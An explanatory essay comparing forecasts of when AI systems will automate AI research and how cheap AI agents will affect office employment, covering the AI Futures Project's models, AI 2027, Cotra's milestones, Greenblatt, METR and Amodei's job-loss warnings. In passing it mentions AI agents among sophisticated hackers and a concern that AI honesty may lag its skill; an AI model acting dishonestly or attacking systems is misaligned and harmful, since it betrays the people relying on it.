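# When AI research will be automated, and what cheap AI agents will do to jobs: the forecasts compared

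## What is being forecast, and by what methods

AI research is automated when AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI, with little or no human labour. These systems are AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, using software tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The leading AI companies are trying to build agents that can do the companies' research, and they sell similar agents to other employers for office work. Forecasters therefore try to predict both when these companies will be able to improve AI without people and how cheap agents will affect employment and pay everywhere else. Some expect AI to take over the research in 2027 or 2028. Some expect offices to cut staff quickly, and others expect gradual change. The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are putting dates on different events.

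### The work of an AI researcher

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes research at an AI company as a cycle. Researchers think of questions, such as whether a new training technique will improve a model or why a model behaves as it does, and decide which ones are worth their time. They design experiments, which largely means writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, which can mean starting a single program or spreading a job over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they read the results, which inform the next round of questions.

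A company can automate this cycle to varying degrees, from using AI to suggest hypotheses to having teams of artificial researchers carry out every stage. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, splits the job into six categories and more than sixty tasks and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it from end to end, with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large parts of the task while a person directs it closely and combines the results. Epoch AI's researchers concede that the ratings are subjective. The list of tasks may also go out of date. For example, artificial researchers might not need to write each other memos, so AI could take over the research without scoring 5 on memo-writing.

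Many of the forecasts divide AI research more coarsely, into coding and research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run and judging what their results mean. Experiments also require computing power, and faster coding does not provide more of it.

### Milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has defined a ladder of milestones that other forecasters now use too. The lowest of the three that matter here, the Automated Coder, is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, defines this more exactly. Running on 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone must be as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI. The engineers might still be useful at that point, but the company would value them less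 than the AI.

A Superhuman AI Researcher also has research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The model's exact definition requires the AI's taste to match that of a research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top person.

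AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines Top-Expert-Dominating AI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not just AI research. To make this testable, the AI Futures Project imagines that the system exists today, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The system qualifies if it could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all of them at once. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suspects that this test is weaker than its designers intended. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) (SWE is software engineering), Greenblatt also requires the AI to beat human experts in any reasonably important field of research that people can do remotely.

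Older forecasts often concern a different milestone, the superhuman coder. For this milestone, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires a company to be able to use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. This is considerably more demanding than an Automated Coder, so dates forecast in 2025 for the superhuman coder are not directly comparable with dates forecast in 2026 for the Automated Coder.

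In *Six milestones for AI automation*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) instead asks how far output would fall if every human in a field stopped working. In farming the answer has always been 100%, because tractors do nothing without people. Cotra defines *adequacy* as the first point at which the loss would be less than 100%, because machines could keep some output going by themselves. At *parity*, losing the AI would slow the field more than losing all the humans. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the humans left, as it would in chess, where a human partner slows a computer down and adds nothing. Cotra gets six milestones by applying these three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems.

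In these terms, an Automated Coder is roughly parity for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is somewhat more than parity for research, because the human team it is compared with consists of the best researchers anywhere. Neither reaches supremacy. Cotra points out that nobody may notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand over its research as soon as AI could barely do it.

Cotra writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, the time until the event is as likely as not to have happened. On the blog Planned Obsolescence in April 2026, Cotra expected research adequacy within a couple of years, thought parity could follow a couple of years later, and put supremacy within another year after that. Cotra's forecast for when AI will be able to do AI research is therefore about two,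 four or five years from the time of writing, depending on the definition. Some changes of definition matter far less. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of research parity by the end of 2028, and about 26% for a condition that seems much harder to meet, that firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%.

### Scenarios, surveys and trends

A scenario forecast describes the future as a story with dates. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and began again. They drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises (in which people play out events in assigned roles), and comments from more than 100 readers. Writing a story makes forecasters say what happens next and to whom, and readers can later check it against events. But each added detail makes the whole story less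 probable, even as it makes the story easier to picture. Eli Lifland, a co-author, agreed with this in an interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He said that the team wrote what it thought most likely for the main points, but also had to fill in details it knew to be unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals.

Surveys collect many people's judgements, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task was 2047, and the median date for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. The respondents put 69 years between the two, even though a machine better than people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Their answers also changed depending on whether the surveyors named a year and asked for a probability or named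 a probability and asked for a year. The AI Futures Project's view that most experts have not thought much about the matter seems right, since people with a settled view would not contradict themselves by decades. Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that an aggregate of forecasting markets gave even odds by 2030, while the most bullish AI companies were talking about 2027 and 2028.

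Trend extrapolation needs a series of measurements, a guess at the shape of the curve, and a finish line. A deliberately crude example from the AI Futures Project uses money. Leading AI companies took in something like $20 billion a year in late 2025, and the figure was growing about 4.1-fold annually. To reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, it must grow 5,000-fold:

ln(5,000) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 6 years

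The trend line therefore reaches that level around the end of 2031. If revenue only doubled each year, the same calculation would give a little over twelve years, or 2038. The group acknowledges that growth in every earlier fast-growing industry has levelled off at some point.

Much of the forecasting in this field extrapolates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon a model must reach can be as uncertain as the rate of growth. Lifland and Jurkovic required an 80% success rate instead, and had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central guess was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Lifland's figure is eighty times Jurkovic's, or a little over six doublings. At their shared estimate of one doubling every 4.5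 months, that difference alone puts their arrival dates more than two years apart.

Forecasters also have to choose what to measure. Researchers at Epoch AI warn of "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easy to count. It is much easier to test whether an AI can fine-tune a small language model than whether it can coordinate five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success. Two people can therefore agree about the benchmarks and still have timelines that differ by decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for multi-decade timelines. A crucial difference between them is how much they think one can infer about the real goal from benchmark scores.

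Trends also break, and according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* the most likely causes are a change in investor mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI accelerating its own development, which would speed progress up. Forecasters try to account for some of these possibilities with larger forecasting models, but those add risks of their own. An error in the code behind the 2025 superhuman-coder forecast made the speedup from AI assistance grow too early. In one worked case, AI should have been speeding up progress 1.87-fold at the halfway point, but the code calculated 3.06-fold. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error shifted the median by about nine months.

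Forecasters combine methods. *AI 2027* rests partly on extrapolated trends, and modellers adjust their models' results by judgement to produce what they call an "all-things-considered" forecast. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding. Lifland adjusted that to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

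### How to read a date

Suppose a forecaster gives these invented chances for some milestone.

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 14% | 34% |
| 2029 | 10% | 44% |
| 2030 | 7% | 51% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 76% |
| Later or never | 24% | – |

The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. The forecaster can name 2027 as the most likely year and still think there is an 80% chance that 2027 will pass without the event. AI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape because an event can happen only a little sooner than expected but could happen much later.

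The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, and their medians were later. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for what the AI Futures Project now calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. When the group published a new model, *The Guardian* and other outlets compared the old mode with the new model's central estimate, which made the forecasts seem to have changed more than they had. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects this.

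Subtracting one median from another is also a misleading way to estimate the time between two milestones. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and Top-Expert-Dominating AI were about 3.5 years apart, but Greenblatt expected the wait between them to be around 1.75 years if parity came before 2035. Each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and those chances add up to push the later median back.

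Many dates also depend on conditions that people omit when they repeat them. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear on this point, and that some of its forecasters had not been following its written description. Its dates now assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible. The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues likewise assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such a forecast can be sound even if a deliberate slowdown delays the milestone by years. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to test a rule that companies wait 60 days before using each new frontier model in their own research. In the model,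 this rule delayed superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at almost everything, by about four months. A 14-day rule delayed it by 37 days.

For employment, the most important distinction is between AI being able to do a task and AI actually doing the job. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on realistic tasks from a wide range of American occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval shortly after the benchmark's release, but the economic effects remained muted. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* describes the steps between capability and a changed workplace, using software as its example. Models first became able to code, and companies then built coding agents that people could use. Early users tried casual "vibe coding" before learning more careful methods. The last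 step is adaptation, or structural transformation. The later steps make up diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and jobs once it is technically possible. The AI Futures Project's three milestones are all dates for when AI reaches a capability. Top-Expert-Dominating AI *could* automate 95% of remote jobs, but people could still hold most of those jobs on the day it arrives.

### Measures of work and pay

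A forecast of mass job loss can come true without a large rise in the unemployment rate, because statistical agencies count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labour force, which is everyone who is working or unemployed. The participation rate is the labour force as a share of all adults. Among 100 adults, of whom 60 work and 4 are looking for work, unemployment is about 6% and participation is 64%. If ten of the workers lose their jobs and keep looking, unemployment rises to about 22%. If the same ten give up looking, unemployment rises only to about 7%, and participation falls to 54%.

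Economists usually adjust wages for inflation. The average wage can rise simply because low-paid people have lost their jobs and dropped out of the calculation. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. It can fall even while pay rises. For example, if national income grows from 100 to 150 and total pay grows from 60 to 75, total pay has risen by a quarter, but the labour share has fallen from 60% to 50%.

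An occupation's exposure to AI is, roughly, the proportion of its tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Economists commonly calculate it from O\*NET, an American database that describes about 1,000 jobs by the tasks and skills they involve. Definitions vary, and some studies count a task only if AI can do it alone. None of these measures is a forecast of job losses. If AI could handle half of an occupation's tasks, the occupation may shrink because the same work needs fewer people, or grow because lower prices attract more customers.

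## The case that AI research will be automated in 2027 or 2028

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public case that AI will take over AI research in 2027 or soon after. Since April 2025 the group has published a scenario, a forecasting model that it revises every few months, and comparisons of the scenario with actual events. The group's forecast dates have moved later and then earlier again, but its argument has stayed much the same. In this argument, AI agents take over the coding at a leading company, so its researchers can set up experiments much faster. The agents also get better at choosing experiments, until the company no longer needs its researchers. AI agents then do the research that improves AI, and the forecasters think there is a good chance that progress keeps speeding up.

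### The scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues follow a fictional company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025 the first AI agents for the general public can order food or look something up in a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable and not widely used. Specialised coding agents are more useful. They take instructions through office chat programs and make large changes to code by themselves, sometimes saving an engineer days of work. By the end of 2025 OpenBrain is building the world's biggest data centres to train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4 required.

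"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its models to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has a superhuman coder, far faster than any of its engineers. By September it has an AI that does research better than its human staff, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence.

The authors' medians were later than this. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, although his model gave December 2028. The model contained mistakes, and he had added the extra time to allow for that possibility.

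Two of the authors had some record as forecasters. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021. He got many things wrong in it, but he predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

### The three stages of the model

In December 2025 the group replaced the models behind *AI 2027* with a new one, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains. The new model tracks a leading company's effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If researchers find a method that needs half the computing power for the same result, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

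In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The forecasters start from time horizons on coding tasks, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, they only have to guess what horizon an Automated Coder needs to estimate when it will arrive. They then adjust this estimate for three factors. Companies may be unable to keep adding chips, electricity and staff at recent rates, which would slow the doubling. AI already helps with research and will help more, which would speed it up. Doublings may also become easier as horizons get longer. The forecasters argue that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length effectively has an infinite horizon. If such an AI will ever exist, the horizon must reach infinity by some date, which is impossible with a constant doubling time.

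This last correction makes a large difference. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, a constant doubling time puts the Automated Coder in 2034, five years later than his accelerating curve does. A constant doubling time of about four months, as seen in recent models, moves the date to 2030.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, and its length depends mostly on research taste. Automating coding speeds up research only to a degree, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. The stage is short if the AI already has fairly good taste when it masters coding and its taste then improves quickly.

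In the third stage, AI does all the research. Better taste makes research more productive, but new ideas also become harder to find, and the model accounts for both effects. Improvements in taste are enough by themselves to keep progress accelerating in 38% of the simulations, but not in the median case. More chips and better coding also help. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three.

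The forecasters enter a range for each uncertain number, and the program runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. Some of the numbers come from data, and the group calls the rest intuitive guesses. Visitors to its website can replace the guesses with their own.

The new model put the superhuman coder three to five years later than the old one had. In Lifland's breakdown of the five-year gap, about two years came from a lower estimate of how much early AI assistance speeds up progress. In the old model, software research never got harder, so doubling the research effort doubled the rate of progress for good. The old model also contained the coding error that made the speed-up grow too early. Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need, since the old model included only labour. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added a year, and revised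 estimates, mostly of time horizons, added the fifth.

With Kokotajlo's settings, the model predicted 2029 for the Automated Coder. He pushed this back to 2030 and put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2031, partly out of caution. He also thought recent progress owed a lot to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which companies could not keep expanding at the same rate. He was quite unsure of all this, and gave a 6% chance that nothing like human-level AI would exist even in 2050.

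### Coding uplift

Kokotajlo was uneasy about relying so heavily on time horizons. Long tasks are expensive to build and to test on people, and he worried that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027. He also did not know whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of a month or of a hundred years. He wrote that he would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it) if someone had measured it well.

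In April 2026 the AI Futures Project was still relying mainly on time horizons, which were growing faster than it had expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was also bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his to mid-2030.

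In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to estimate when coding will be automated, one based on uplift and one on revenue. Each forecaster now chooses his own weights for the three methods, and all three give uplift the most weight.

The simple version of the uplift method fits on a few lines. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract one and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

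log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, the wait is 15 months and the date is November 2027. The table gives these and other results, using figures the forecasters discuss.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time (months) | Uplift needed | Wait (months) | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
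| 2x | 3.5 | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |

Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x, the median in the full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. The starting uplift matters much more, and it is poorly known. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4x (geometric mean). Kokotajlo took 1.04x as something like a lower bound, from a METR study of software developers that found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought its result was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

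The doubling time is uncertain too. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. But the last survey was about Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's long-run trend, and correcting for this gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both thought uplift seemed to be growing more slowly.

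For the revenue method, the group fits a curve relating the leading AI company's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one number. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and in August the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a company using more of its chips to serve customers. The forecasters expect growth to slow, and assume revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year.

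Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. I would give it less weight than agreement between three separate measurements, because one person supplied all the guesses and the group says it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

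Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time in August, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. His model's estimate was 70%, which he thought was too confident. He suspected that AI's technical skill might improve faster than its honesty and judgement, which could limit its usefulness. But he also cited early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. If that result holds more widely, the second stage of the model could be short.

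### Comparing events with the scenario

The group also checks its forecasts against *AI 2027*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. The August update gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the choice of measures and how they are averaged.

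If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo calculated that at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. At 65%, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delay.

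The average can hide how far the most important measure, AI's contribution to research speed, was behind the scenario. It was much further behind than the other measures, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario. The rise from 65% is also not a clean measure of acceleration, because the list of predictions changed between the two gradings. In August the group dropped the 2025 predictions about benchmarks and computing power and added newer ones.

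Some of the story's predictions have been more accurate than others. The group considers the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. In the mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI companies' projects and gives them priority for chips, but the group has seen no sign of that. OpenBrain has also secured itself against sophisticated criminal hackers by that point in the story. The group does not think Anthropic or OpenAI had done so, at least if current AI agents are counted among the attackers.

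### The forecast of November 2026

Less than three months after the August update, the group changed its forecast again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. They say this surprised them, since in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

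Making AI progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. In the AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it, they would have to work about eight times as fast.

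Other forecasters reacted similarly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that full automation was closer than he had thought and that AI was approaching it faster. The AI Futures Project used a simple model by Davidson as one of six ways to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
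| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming that software progress can accelerate without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

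Two rows list two dates each because the result depends on an assumption. The research-taste method gives July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in their settings. The index method gives December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no real help a year earlier, so the whole speed-up has happened since.

For the last method, the forecasters ran their existing model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for reaching a Superhuman AI Researcher in these simulations was February 2027. This is earlier than the simple methods give, because these simulations usually start with better research taste and because AI continues to speed up the work. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because that implies slower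 growth than most of the remaining simulations had.

All the authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The next table shows how far Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their forecasts. The milestones differ between rows, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
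|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2028 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2031; superhuman coder in 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in 2030; Superhuman AI Researcher in 2031 | Automated Coder in mid-2032 | A new model with a smaller speed-up from early AI assistance |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; more capable coding agents |
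| August 2026 | 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | Slightly earlier than in April | Coding uplift and revenue added to the model |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration |

The April update's starting points are late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland, slightly earlier than the December figures. The update also moved their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier.

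### Objections and replies

The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the original timeline models in 2025, particularly the shape of their curves. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times (4.5, 4.05, 3.645 months and so on) never add up to more than 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at one minute or one day. The forecast then depends mostly on the choice of curve. In the 2025 model, changing from an accelerating curve to a steady exponential moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to September 2028.

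The group still prefers an accelerating curve, because it expects AI eventually to handle tasks of any length. That is a good argument that the curve must steepen at some point, but not for any particular date. The move to coding uplift answers the objection better, because the group's dates depend much less on acceleration in uplift, though it expects some.

Critics also complained that the 2025 models made guesses look like calculations. The forecasters largely accept this. They say that their model should not be trusted completely, and Kokotajlo moved its December dates back a year using his own judgement. They reply that people who forecast by intuition are guessing too, and that with a model others can at least see the guesses and dispute them.

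The shifting dates are harder to assess. The group had always said it would revise its forecasts in both directions, and forecasts should change with new evidence. But a forecaster who already expects to move a date earlier should do so now. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information favouring earlier dates and expected his next revision to be in that direction, which suggests that his published median was later than his own evidence warranted. The later shifts are also large given how precisely the dates are stated. Within eleven months, Lifland went from expecting automated coding in mid-2032 to expecting automated research, a more demanding milestone, in 2027, at least four and a half years earlier.

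The November forecast relies on a model that gave less than a 4% chance to something that happened, so either the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no strong conclusion. Filtering the simulations does not fix the model, because the forecast then relies on the few runs that happened to fit. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but they are not independent, since most draw on Anthropic's figures or on METR's assessment of Anthropic. If these sources overstate the speed-up, most of the methods will give dates that are too early.

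Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that they probably overstate it. METR did not rule out that Anthropic had sharply increased the computing power it gives to experiments. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such an increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers are becoming more productive has good reason to give them more computing power.

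He also doubts the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff, which reached 12x in October. He calculates that even a 7x uplift would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, and he suspects that the researchers would disagree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, their answers implied an uplift of about 1.3x. The total uplift must be somewhat higher, as Tadepalli accepts, because OpenAI's question compared current models with an older one, GPT-5.2. But any method that extrapolates uplift would give later dates if it started from a lower figure.

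Tadepalli also objects to the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because an AI that is excellent at AI research might still lack the data it needs to master other kinds of work. METR found nothing at Anthropic that bears on this, and the model's documentation describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. I think this objection is right, and it makes the 35% to 65% forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI considerably weaker than the forecast for research.

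*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares *AI 2027* with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. The tasks that AI can finish with 80% reliability in the scenario are more than 110 times as long as those it can finish at either company. The August grading's figure of 70% to 90% came from different measures, such as benchmark scores. Reality looks much further behind the scenario on AI research, which is the work the scenario is about.

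Mowshowitz (2026) is a doubter whose position is close to the group's. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks people are right to expect automation sooner, but that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it is only a possibility.

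### The effect of a slowdown

The group's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down, and by late 2026 some people were trying to. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining (the long first phase of training) for its next model by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses far less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how long dangerous capabilities would be postponed.

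Waiting periods have a larger effect, because they stop a company from using each new model to build the next one. Amodei said Anthropic would try waiting 14 days. Lifland expects that doing so throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. This estimate assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

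Delays of this size would not change a forecast of 2027 or 2028 much. The AI Futures Project itself wants a much longer delay. It argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement, and that making superintelligence safe will take many years. If companies did pause, the project's forecast dates would no longer apply.

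## The case that cheap agents will soon displace office workers

Some forecasters expect many office workers to lose their jobs to cheap agents at about the same time as AI researchers lose theirs, or sooner. They argue that if an agent can do a whole office job for far less than a salary, employers will stop hiring people for that job, and the people who would have done it will find that agents can do most other office jobs too.

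### Junior programmers in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* briefly describes jobs in late 2026, shortly before AI takes over research at the fictional company OpenBrain. OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which is "10x cheaper than Agent-1" and easier to adapt to particular uses. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that AI "has started to take jobs, but has also created new ones". Junior software engineers are in trouble because the AI can do "everything taught by a CS degree", while people who can manage teams of AIs and check their work earn a great deal. The stock market has risen 30% during the year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

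Readers can now check the predicted stock market rise and protest size against actual figures. The price claim is harder to check because, although companies publish their prices, someone must first decide which real models correspond to Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini. The passage gives no figure for the trouble among junior programmers, but the direction looks right. *Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records up to September 2025 and reports a 20% fall since late 2022 in the number of software developers aged 22 to 25. That fall came before the months the passage describes, and the data do not establish that cheap agents caused it. The claim that AI both takes and creates jobs is too vague to be proved wrong.

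### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a much stronger forecast in a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He gave no probability. In one future he imagined, cancer is cured and the economy grows 10% a year, but a fifth of people are out of work.

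Axios reported that he and others expected employers to suddenly notice how much they could save, then stop creating new jobs, stop replacing people who left, and finally replace their remaining staff with agents. If employers act in that order, young people looking for a first job will suffer well before mass layoffs.

American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. To raise it to 10%, about 6% of the people now working would have to lose their jobs and keep looking for new ones. To raise it to 20%, about one worker in six would have to do so. One part of Amodei's forecast could also come true without the other, since half of entry-level office jobs could disappear with a much smaller rise in unemployment if most of the people affected found other work.

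Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no job. In May he sounded more hopeful. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive.

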